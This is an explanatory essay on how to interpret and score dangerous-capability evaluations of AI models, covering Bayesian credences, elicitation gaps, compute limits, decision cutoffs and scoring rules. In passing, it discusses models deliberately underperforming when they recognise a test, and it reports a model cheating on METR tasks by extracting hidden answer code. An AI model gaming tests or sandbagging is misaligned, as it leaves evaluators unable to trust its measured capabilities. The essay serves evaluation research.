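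Out of 1,000 models in Juniper's position, 200 would have crossed the threshold, and 60 of those would score below the alert score. Of the 800 that had not crossed, 760 would score below it. That makes 820 low-scoring models, of which 60 have crossed, or 7.3%. As a formula:

credence = (0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.82 ≈ 7%

If Juniper had completed an intrusion, the credence would have risen to 78%, because 140 of the 180 models with at least one success would have crossed the threshold.

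The answer changes a lot with the inputs, all of which are illustrative:

| Prior | Crossed models scoring below the alert score | Other models scoring below it | Credence after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 95% | 7% |
| 5% | 30% | 95% | 2% |
| 50% | 30% | 95% | 24% |
| 20% | 10% | 95% | 3% |
| 20% | 60% | 95% | 14% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| 20% | 30% | 60% | 11% |

If models that have crossed the threshold get low scores as often as models that haven't, a low score leaves the probability that Juniper has crossed it at 20%. With that 20% prior and a decision cutoff of 5%, a low score could justify releasing Juniper without extra safeguards only if the test catches more than 80% of models that have crossed.

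The hardest input to estimate is the share of models that have crossed the threshold but would score below the alert score. Evaluators can't count past cases, because hardly anyone has established afterwards whether a model had crossed. They can instead calculate the share from an assumed success rate. For example, a model with an 11% chance of completing each intrusion would fail all ten about 30% of the time. But someone still has to judge how often a model that had crossed would complete these particular intrusions.

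Kaur recommends measuring how often the testers' procedure reveals a capability by running it on a positive control, a reference model known to have that capability. If the procedure often fails to reveal the capability in the reference model, its failure on a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur says developers routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often the procedure worked on them.

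Evaluators need to know how often a red-teaming campaign succeeds against acceptable models as well as dangerous ones. Suppose it succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If the success rate against acceptable models is 85% instead, a failure divides the odds by only 1.5. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert tries a hundred prompts, because each prompt builds on the last.

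A model that has only just crossed the threshold is also harder to detect than one far past it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) places tests on a single scale of danger and uses the most dangerous ability the tests reveal as its estimate. In the paper's model, this estimate can be far too low but is never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger, the chance of missing a crossing is e^(−rd), where r is that sensitivity and d is how far past the threshold the model is. When rd is 1.2, the chance of a miss is 30%. At half that distance it is 55%, which would raise the credence for Juniper from 7% to about 13%.

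AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that confidence in an argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability should fall as the model's test results approach the threshold.

### What more trials cannot fix

More trials reduce misses due to bad luck, but some misses would happen however many trials the evaluator ran. Suppose that, if Juniper had crossed the threshold, these tests would have a 20% chance of failing to show it no matter how often they were repeated. More trials could then lower the chance of a miss from 30% to 20%, but not below that. After negative results, the credence that Juniper had crossed the threshold would settle at about 5% instead of approaching zero.

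One reason is that test tasks are proxies. A bound from 299 trials covers tasks of the same kind, and Juniper's practice network has no defenders who react. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether performance on a safe proxy task predicts performance on similar tasks before relying on it. Their example of strong prediction is an R² above 0.25, which means the proxy accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in the other task but could still leave most of it unexplained.

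In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study the mathematical limits of testing. Random sampling can establish a model's average performance on a defined pool of tasks, even if the evaluator knows nothing about how the model works. If the model will face many settings that have little in common, the evaluator needs separate samples for each. But the paper proves that testing a model only from the outside can't, in general, show whether it performs perfectly on every task in a large family or makes a few errors, because the errors may all fall on untested cases. Similarly, a model might fail against every network in the test and succeed against a kind that the testers left out.

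The elicitation gap is another reason. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws. Another team gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. A statistical interval around the original 5% would not have accounted for this improvement, because it would have covered only the model's performance with the original tools.

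The amount of computing a model is allowed to use is now one of the clearest sources of the gap, at least in cyber tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. The average attempt at the higher limit cost around $10, which a real attacker could easily afford. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it across a capability threshold.

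AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives a larger example. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, frontier models could complete 80% of cyber tasks that take a skilled person roughly 2 hours. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens gave the same success rate on tasks that take roughly 14 hours. Low limits cut off the longest tasks first, and those tend to resemble the threat most closely. In one 20-hour simulated attack, no model that AISI tested finished with a limit below 30 million tokens.

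AISI recommends plotting the score against the computing limit. If the score is still rising when the test stops, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Extra computing didn't help on a set of health questions, where every model's score levelled off within the usual limit. AISI thinks the gains are greatest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

The testing method matters as well as the limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the source of those results, let a model submit up to 999 answers in a single attempt. This method suits threats in which failures have no consequences for the attacker.

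Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have found everything the model can do. For misuse, they accept the weaker standard that evaluators must draw out more of the model's capabilities than attackers could. Evaluators have some advantages, since they may be able to train the model for the dangerous task or use a version without safety training. They lose these advantages if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it. The weaker standard also gives little assurance about a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had found.

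Finally, a model may recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Repeating the test doesn't help if the model underperforms every time, and a long run of failures may make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. A positive control doesn't solve this either. Kaur points out that if the reference model performs as well as it can and the new model doesn't, the evaluator will overestimate how often the procedure reveals the capability in the new model.

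### A laboratory trial with no significant effect

The 153-person biology trial that CSIS cites shows how much a non-significant result can leave uncertain. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025. Participants spent up to eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

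Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting far more people to succeed, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the 6.6% success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%.

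A null result should change someone's mind only a little. Suppose someone had a 20% credence that AI doubled the odds and otherwise expected no effect. If a trial finds nothing 64% of the time when AI doubles the odds and 95% of the time when it has no effect, then by Bayes' rule a null result lowers that credence only to about 14%.

The trial's other results make "no significant effect" a poor summary of its findings. In an analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under their statistical model, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at 85.5%. The group with AI also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after the fact, so it deserves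 less weight than a planned one.

Whether the interval is reassuring depends on how much help would be dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues use a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that matters, and the whole interval lies below that. But the trial hasn't ruled out a twofold increase, which might be enough to cross the capability threshold. They therefore recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers choose the largest acceptable effect in advance and claim safety only if the data show that the true effect is smaller.

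*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also favours estimates with intervals over sorting results into "significant" and "non-significant". However, it sets a significance level of 0.005 for new claims of an effect, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues would use the usual 0.05 and enough participants for 95% power. With the same number of participants, a study would miss more real effects at the stricter level, so the looser one makes more sense when a miss could contribute to a catastrophe.

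The trial may also understate what the models could do. Participants had four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to it. Participants also struggled to get correct genetic sequences from the models. But people who used the models more did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this. The researchers still caution against using the trial as an estimate of worst-case risk.

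### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR tested the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and got results that differed by more than a factor of 20 depending on how it counted the model's cheating. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR estimates it from over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

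METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a flaw in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software setup.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
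| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The interval of 5 to 40 hours contains neither of the other estimates. It reflects the uncertainty that remains after METR decides how to treat cheating, so a reader who saw only that row would badly underestimate the measurement's uncertainty.

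None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it properly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success credits the model with hours of programming it may not have done. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed. The right rule also depends on the threat. Exploiting a flaw in a test is weak evidence of whether a model can carry out a long research project, but it may be relevant to whether the model can break into computer systems.

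METR considered none of the estimates robust, but still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This is reasonable when a test gives little usable evidence, since the credence then stays close to the prior. However, the conclusion is only as reliable as the evidence behind that prior, which included benchmark scores that came from OpenAI.

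## Scoring verdicts, and when a verdict misleads

METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol was either right or wrong, but a single verdict reveals little about how far to trust the evaluator. To judge that, someone has to compare a whole series of verdicts with what the models could really do. An evaluator who may write only "crossed" or "not crossed" gets one of four outcomes each time:

| | The model had crossed | The model had not crossed |
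|---|---|---|
| Verdict "crossed" | Hit | False alarm |
| Verdict "not crossed" | Miss | Correct all-clear |

Several scores come from counting these outcomes:

- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right.
- Sensitivity is the share of crossed models that the evaluator catches. The rest is the miss rate.
- Specificity is the share of uncrossed models that the evaluator clears.
- The share of alarms that are right is the number of hits divided by the number of "crossed" verdicts.

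### Accuracy and the base rate

Hardly anyone has a real record to score, so this example uses an invented one. Two evaluators assess the same 100 models, of which 5 have crossed the threshold. The base rate, the share of assessed models that have actually crossed, is 5%. The lazy evaluator runs no tests and writes "not crossed" every time. The careful evaluator catches 4 of the 5 crossed models and raises 11 false alarms.

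| | Lazy evaluator | Careful evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 0 | 4 |
| Misses | 5 | 1 |
| False alarms | 0 | 11 |
| Correct all-clears | 95 | 84 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 88% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 88% |
| Share of alarms that are right | No alarms | 27% |

The lazy evaluator has higher accuracy but catches nothing. The careful evaluator has four fewer misses and 11 more false alarms, so the careful verdicts are better if a miss is more than 2.75 times as bad as a false alarm (11 divided by 4). If a miss is 50 times as bad, the lazy evaluator's errors are as bad as 250 false alarms, and the careful evaluator's are as bad as 61.

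Treating every model as having crossed the threshold would produce 95 false alarms and no misses. If a miss is worse than 84 false alarms, this policy does the least harm, and the careful evaluator's verdicts are no longer good enough to act on.

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that judging by accuracy amounts to assuming that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. That is a strange assumption for catastrophic risks, but judging by accuracy is common. When they used an AI model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

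The share of alarms that are right also depends on the base rate. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the careful evaluator's alarms would be right 87% of the time if half the models had crossed the threshold, but only 6.5% of the time if 1% had. An evaluator who tests only the most capable models will therefore tend to have more reliable alarms than an equally skilled one who tests every model.

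### Finley's tornadoes

Weather forecasters argued about how to score yes-or-no forecasts in 1884. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps spent that spring forecasting whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. He forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, and he forecast no tornado 2,703 times and was wrong 23 times. Overall, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct.

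Two months after Finley published his results, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have scored 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time. But that would have missed all 51 tornadoes, including the 28 that Finley caught. Finley's forecasts were the better choice if missing a tornado was more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm (his 72 false alarms divided by the 28 tornadoes he caught).

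The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a different score, sensitivity minus the share of non-events that set off an alarm. Finley gets 0.52, the careful evaluator would get 0.68, and anyone who always gives the same forecast gets zero.

Peirce's score fixes the problem with accuracy, but it also sets how much a miss counts relative to a false alarm. With 5 crossed models and 95 uncrossed ones, each miss lowers the score by 1/5 and each false alarm by 1/95, so a miss counts as much as 19 false alarms. In Finley's data it counts as much as 54. These ratios depend on the base rate, not on how much damage a tornado or a dangerous model does. Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit per forecast, which Murphy thinks may have been the first mathematical treatment of the value of forecasts. This formula is better for capability verdicts because the forecaster has to state how much each kind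 of error matters.

### Deriving the decision cutoff

Let p be the probability a developer assigns to a model having crossed the threshold. Let F be the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss, each measured relative to the right decision.

If the developer applies the safeguards, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at an expected cost of (1 − p)F. If it doesn't, the expected cost is pM. Applying them is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which means when p is above:

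cutoff = F / (F + M)

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff for applying safeguards is a 1/51, or about 2%, probability that the model has crossed the threshold. A developer could be 97% sure that a model has not crossed it and still be right to apply the safeguards.

Juniper's 5% cutoff comes from the same formula. A false alarm wastes $5 million on safeguards. A miss leads to an expected loss of $100 million but saves the $5 million, so its net cost is $95 million. The cutoff is therefore 5 / (5 + 95), or 5%.

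The same rule appears in machine learning and medicine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends that a classifier choose the label with the lowest expected loss. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives doctors an equivalent formula for the probability of disease above which they should treat a patient when no further tests are available.

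A low cutoff produces many false alarms even if the evaluator's credences are excellent. Roulston and Smith work this out for Aesop's shepherd boy in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Six villagers who run up the hill for an hour lose $60 of work, and a wolf would eat $600 of sheep, so the boy should call them whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false even if he did nothing wrong. With a 2% cutoff, up to 98% could be false.

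People stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms. Roulston and Smith model this by assuming that people comply less often when the cutoff for warnings is lower. In the simplest version of their model, where every forecast probability is equally common and acting costs very little compared with the loss, the best cutoff rises to about 58%. But for rare events and a public that tolerates few false alarms, raising the cutoff reduced the expected cost by less than 5%. The effect probably matters more for an outside evaluator, whose warnings a developer can ignore, than for a developer that applies its own safeguards.

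The answer also depends on whose costs go into the formula. If Juniper's developer would bear only $10 million of the $100 million loss, its private cutoff would be 50%, while the cutoff for society would still be 5%. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar disagreement over which AI companies to audit, based on whether people think it is worse to audit companies needlessly or to miss dangerous ones.

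### Safeguards that prevent part of the harm

Safeguards rarely prevent all of the loss. If they cost C and prevent a share s of a loss L, they are worth applying when the credence is above:

cutoff = C / (s × L)

If Juniper's safeguards prevented half of the $100 million loss, the cutoff would double to 10%, and if they prevented a quarter, it would be 20%. If they prevented less than 5%, they would not be worth their cost even if the developer were certain that Juniper had crossed the threshold. At the evaluator's credence of 7%, they have to prevent at least 71% of the loss to pay for themselves.

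A higher cutoff means that this safeguard is poor value for money and that the developer should consider a stronger response, not that the model is less dangerous. Suppose the safeguards prevent half of the loss, while holding Juniper back would cost $20 million and prevent all of it. The cheapest choice is then to release the model as it is if the credence is below 10%, add the safeguards if it is between 10% and 30%, and hold the model back if it is above 30%.

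Djulbegovic and colleagues use a similar formula for medical treatments, and warn that doctors can count the chance of an outcome twice if they define a disease by the outcome that treatment is supposed to prevent. Evaluators could easily make the same mistake, because some capability thresholds are defined in terms of expected harm.

For Juniper, the $100 million already includes a 2% chance that someone uses the capability to cause $5 billion of damage. An evaluator who also multiplied the credence by that 2% would report 0.14% instead of 7%. The expected loss would then be $140,000 instead of $7 million, and the developer would wrongly skip the safeguards. To avoid this, Djulbegovic and colleagues would drop the separate probability of disease and look only at the risk of the outcome. For Juniper, that means applying the safeguards if the expected loss from release, counting each probability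 once, exceeds C / s.

### When nobody can price a catastrophe

One objection is that nobody can put a number on the harm a catastrophe would cause. Any figure for a pandemic would be largely invented, and a developer could pick one that allowed it to release its model.

The objection is right that such figures are imprecise, but the formula needs only their ratio, and a rough ratio is often enough. With a credence of 7%, the developer has to decide whether a miss would be more than about 13 times as bad as a false alarm (93 divided by 7). If a miss means a pandemic and a false alarm means a few months of lost sales, most people could answer that without putting a dollar figure on either. The problem is harder when the credence is tiny and the loss is enormous, because the answer then depends on numbers that nobody can estimate well.

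The alternative is to set a maximum miss rate, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes it as ruling out every procedure that misses too many cases, then picking the one with the fewest false alarms from the rest. A safety board could agree to miss no more than one in 20 of the models that have crossed the threshold, without having to agree on the value of a life.

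The board would still be deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid a miss, though. Suppose the careful evaluator could catch all five models that crossed the threshold, rather than four, only by lowering the alert score so far that false alarms rose from 11 to 35. A maximum miss rate of 20% would let the evaluator stop at four, but a maximum of 10% would require all five, so a board that chose 10% would be accepting 24 more false alarms to avoid one more miss. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (Tian and Feng, 2021) uses this connection to turn problems with fixed error limits into cost-sensitive ones.

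A limit on the miss rate also doesn't limit the number of misses. If an evaluator misses 5% of the models that have crossed the threshold, 1,000 assessments will produce an average of 0.5 misses when the base rate is 1%, and 25 when it is 50%.

Proving that a procedure stays within the limit is harder still. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of these methods, warns that tuning a procedure until its observed error rate equals the limit leaves a substantial chance that the true rate is higher. If an evaluator tested five models that had crossed the threshold and caught all five, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would still be 45%. Lowering that bound to 5% would require catching 59 out of 59, by the same arithmetic that applies to runs of failed trials. No developer has close to 59 models that it knows have crossed a dangerous-capability threshold.

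A policy can therefore reasonably set a maximum miss rate, but for now nobody could show that they had complied with it.

### Scoring "not ruled out"

Many published verdicts are "not ruled out", which doesn't fit the table of four outcomes. Chow (1957) studied a similar problem in machines that read printed characters, and gave separate weights to errors, correct readings and missing answers, so that a machine could give no answer when its reading was too likely to be wrong.

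*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's rule for a choice between two answers. If the penalty is 1 for either kind of error and c for declining to answer, the classifier should decline whenever the probability of the first answer is between c and 1 − c. With c at 0.2, it should answer only if that probability is below 20% or above 80%.

The range of credences that justifies a verdict of "not ruled out" shifts when one error is worse than the other. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 50 for a miss and 0.2 for "not ruled out", perhaps because that verdict leads to a further round of testing that settles the matter. If p is the evaluator's credence that the threshold has been crossed, "not crossed" has an expected penalty of 50p, which is below 0.2 only if p is below 0.4%. "Crossed" has an expected penalty of 1 − p, which is below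 0.2 only if p is above 80%. Between those limits, "not ruled out" has the lowest expected penalty. When misses are this much worse than false alarms, a developer may be right to use the phrase often.

If "not ruled out" carries no penalty, it is the best verdict whenever the evaluator is less than completely certain. An evaluator who always writes it can never be wrong, because it is literally true of every model.

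Adding two more evaluators to the example of the 100 models shows how this affects a score. One writes "not ruled out" every time. The other is selective, and writes "crossed" for 3 models (2 of which have crossed), "not ruled out" for 20 (3 of which have crossed) and "not crossed" for the remaining 77 (none of which have crossed). The table shows how each evaluator's total loss, measured in false alarms, depends on what follows a verdict of "not ruled out".

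| Evaluator | Nothing, and it counts as no error | Further testing, at 0.2 each | The same safeguards as "crossed" | The same release as "not crossed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not ruled out" | 0 | 20 | 95 | 250 |
| Selective | 1 | 5 | 18 | 151 |
| Careful | 61 | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Lazy | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

When "not ruled out" carries no penalty, the evaluator who provides no information gets a perfect score. A penalty of 0.2 is enough to put the selective evaluator ahead. If the developer releases "not ruled out" models without safeguards, the selective evaluator does worse than the careful one, because the three models in that group that crossed the threshold now count as misses.

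The right way to score a "not ruled out" verdict depends on what the developer does next. Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 4 should count as an alarm because it led to stricter safeguards, and so should OpenAI's August verdict on Astra, which slowed the model's development. Google's wording for Gemini 4 Argon is too vague to score as a claim about the model, but the safeguards Google added could still prove necessary or unnecessary.

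Tests of AI models' factual knowledge often have the reverse problem. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that widely used benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, so a model does better by guessing. Ravikumar rescored eight models on a set of factual questions, subtracting a point for each wrong answer. GPT-4o fell from second place to sixth, behind a model that had attempted only about a quarter of the questions. A model that never answered would have outscored all eight.

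Ravikumar accepts that this last result can be right given the penalties involved and still be useless for comparing models, and recommends publishing each model's abstention rate alongside its score. Publishing how often an evaluator writes "not ruled out" would help in the same way with capability verdicts. An evaluator with no errors in 100 verdicts has earned some trust if 20 of them were "not ruled out", but none if all 100 were.

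### When a correct verdict misleads

Suppose a developer with a cutoff of 5% assesses three models in a row and has credences of 0.5%, 1.5% and 4.5% that they have crossed the capability threshold. It writes "not crossed" each time, and each time it is right. If the credence triples again for the next model, it will reach 13.5%, and the developer will need safeguards that could take months to build. Anyone who had seen the credences could have started preparing earlier, but nobody could have seen the trend from the three identical verdicts.

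Evaluators can also track distance from the threshold directly. If they use a single scale of danger, as Bova and colleagues do, they can work out how far capabilities might advance past a threshold before the tests detect the crossing. They couldn't do this from a record of "crossed" and "not crossed".

A verdict can also be right by luck. The lazy evaluator correctly clears all 95 uncrossed models, whereas the careful evaluator clears only 84. A run of correct "not crossed" verdicts is therefore, if anything, slight evidence of a lazy evaluator. The careful evaluator's advantage shows only on crossed models. Until one is assessed, a good record of "not crossed" verdicts mainly reflects a low base rate. At a base rate of 5%, a series of 20 independent assessments has a 36% chance of including no crossed models.

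Even a verdict based on excellent evidence may be useless to someone who weighs false alarms against misses differently from whoever set the threshold. In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018) compared the losses from two classifiers for users whose relative weighting of the two errors varied evenly across the whole range. With a fixed cutoff of 50%, the average losses were 0.510 and 0.375. When each user could set a cutoff to match their own weighting, the losses fell to 0.328 and 0.231. Both fell by more than a third with the same scores, but users can set their own cutoffs only if they are given the scores and not just a yes or no.

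A published verdict tells readers only whether the developer's credence is above the developer's own cutoff. Suppose a developer has a 3% credence that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and reports "not crossed" because its cutoff is 5%. A government with a cutoff of 2% would want safeguards, but it can't tell that from the verdict.

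## Scoring probabilities, and when a calibrated one misleads

If the developer published its 3% credence, the government could apply its own 2% cutoff, but it would still need to know whether the developer's credences are reliable. Checking that requires a series of cases, as it does for verdicts, and also a score that rewards evaluators for reporting what they believe.

### Three scores for a credence

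Let p be the evaluator's credence that a model has crossed the threshold, and let y be 1 if it had and 0 if it hadn't. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two:

Brier score = (p − y)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The score comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) reports that people in that field had been arguing about how to check forecasts for more than half a century.

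The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to the correct answer. It is −ln p if the model had crossed the threshold and −ln(1 − p) if it hadn't. A perfect score is again zero, but there is no upper limit.

The spherical score divides p, the probability given to the correct answer, by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Higher is better, and a perfect score is 1.

| Credence | What was true | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
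|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Crossed | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | Crossed | 0.81 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | Not crossed | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.99995 |
| 10% | Not crossed | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.994 |

*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) shows that all three scores rank evaluators in the same order on a single yes-or-no claim. The scores differ in how much better they rate one evaluator than another. If the model had crossed the threshold, saying 10% instead of 1% reduces the Brier penalty by only 17% but halves the logarithmic penalty. Because of these differences, the scores can rank evaluators differently when averaged over many cases.

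### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is best when evaluators report the probability they actually hold. Suppose an evaluator believes q and reports p. The expected Brier score is then:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The evaluator can't change the last term, and the squared term is smallest when p equals q. Any other report has a worse expected score, so the Brier score is proper. The logarithmic and spherical scores are proper too.

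Absolute error, the plain distance between p and y, looks just as reasonable but isn't proper. Its expected value is:

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + (1 − 2q)p

If q is below 50%, the expected error rises with p, so the best report is zero. Juniper's evaluator, who believes the probability is 7%, would have an expected error of 0.13 if they reported 7% and 0.07 if they reported 0%. Scoring evaluators this way would push them to report zero for every model they thought was more likely than not to be below the threshold.

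Even a proper score encourages honesty only if evaluators care about their average score. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) uses football prediction tournaments to explain how prizes can undermine that honesty. If only the winner gets a prize, people in second or third place near the end will report bolder probabilities than they believe, because honest ones won't get them to first. A bonus for beating a target score has the same flaw. Evaluators' attitudes to risk can also distort their reports, though Bickel calculates that the distortion is often small, and in many situations smallest with the logarithmic score. An evaluator whose employer wants to release the model probably has a stronger reason than any of these to misreport a credence.

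### The penalty for saying zero

If an evaluator gives a 0% probability that a model has crossed the threshold, and it has, the logarithmic score is infinite, and so is the evaluator's average score, however good their other probabilities were.

Even serious forecasters can get an infinite logarithmic score. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compares forecasts of whether a solar flare would occur the next day. The Korean Space Weather Agency's average logarithmic score was infinite, so at least one of its forecasts was both certain and wrong. Its Brier score of 0.184 was still better than the 0.193 of Trinity College Dublin, whose logarithmic score was finite.

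The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Dimitriadis and colleagues quote, found the infinite penalty unacceptable. He also objected that the logarithmic score gives too much weight to small differences between small probabilities. Probabilities of 0.001% and 0.1% may both mean "almost certainly not", and no evaluator could tell them apart from ten failed intrusions. But if the model had crossed the threshold, their logarithmic scores would differ by 4.6, as much as the scores for 1% and 100%.

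There are good arguments on the other side:

- Someone who really assigns a probability of zero can't learn from evidence, because Bayes' rule leaves a prior of zero at zero. MacKay cites "Cromwell's rule", which is never to give a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything conceivable. MacKay also compares the infinite penalty to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game.
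- The logarithmic score fits the way people should update their trust in experts. Suppose Evaluator A says 1%, Evaluator B says 10%, and the model had crossed. Someone who trusted them equally should now give B ten times as much weight, and the gap between their logarithmic scores is exactly the logarithm of ten. Bickel notes that no other proper score has this connection.
- Errors near zero matter more for rare dangers. Under the Brier score, saying 1% when the right answer is 5% has the same expected cost as saying 46% when it is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the first mistake costs about 13 times as much as the second. (The spherical score is harshest on mistakes near 50%, which makes it a poor fit here.)

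The logarithmic score also penalizes understatement more heavily than overstatement. Saying 1% when the right answer is 10% carries about twice the expected penalty of saying 10% when the right answer is 1%. The Brier score penalizes those two errors equally, which Selten considered a virtue, but which looks more like a weakness for catastrophic risks.

The logarithmic score seems better for low credences if the scorer sets a floor on the probabilities. With a floor of 0.1%, the worst penalty for understating a danger is 6.9, so one reckless forecast of zero no longer outweighs the rest of the record. The choice of floor is a matter of judgement, but it should be well below any cutoff that people will act on.

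MacKay describes another proper score for rare events such as earthquakes. A forecaster who gives the event probability p receives 1 − p, minus a penalty of −ln p if the event occurs. For small p this is almost the logarithmic score with its sign reversed and 1 added, so it also gives an infinite penalty when an event given probability zero occurs. All of these scores can be written as averages over possible decision cutoffs, which matters when choosing between them.

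### Calibration and discrimination

An average score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so an evaluator can't tell from the score alone which one to improve. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it is perfect, claims given 10% prove true one time in ten. Discrimination is how much the stated probabilities differ between models that had crossed the threshold and models that had not.

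Murphy, the historian of Finley's tornado forecasts, published a way to separate them in 1973. Put all the models that received the same credence into a group. Let pₖ be the credence for group k, fₖ the share of that group that had crossed, and f the base rate across all groups. By the same algebra as in the proof above, the average Brier score within a group is (pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ). Averaging over all the models gives:

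Brier score = average of (pₖ − fₖ)² − average of (fₖ − f)² + f(1 − f)

The three terms are miscalibration, discrimination (which Murphy called resolution) and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so the evaluator can't change it. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends this decomposition to every proper score.

An evaluator can easily be calibrated without discriminating between riskier and safer models. Suppose half of all models have a 9% chance of having crossed the threshold and half have a 1% chance, so the base rate is 5%. An evaluator who reports 5% for every model is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who can tell the two groups apart and reports 9% or 1% accordingly.

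| | Says 5% for every model | Says 9% or 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.0016 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.0475 | 0.0459 |

The first evaluator has told the developer nothing about which models to guard, but the two evaluators' scores differ by only about 3%. Their logarithmic scores, 0.199 and 0.179, differ by about 10%.

The credences differ much more in how useful they are to a developer. As with Juniper, suppose safeguards cost $5 million per model and prevent an expected loss of $100 million if the model has crossed the threshold. For 100 models, a developer that hears 5% every time faces an expected cost of $500 million, whether it safeguards all of them, none of them or a random half. A developer that hears 9% for half the models and 1% for the rest can safeguard the 50 riskier ones for $250 million and accept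 an expected loss of $50 million on the others, for a total of $300 million, or 40% less.

It would also be hard to tell from their records that the second evaluator was better. Individual results vary so much that the expected gap between the two Brier scores would reach twice its standard error only after about 460 settled cases, far more than anyone has.

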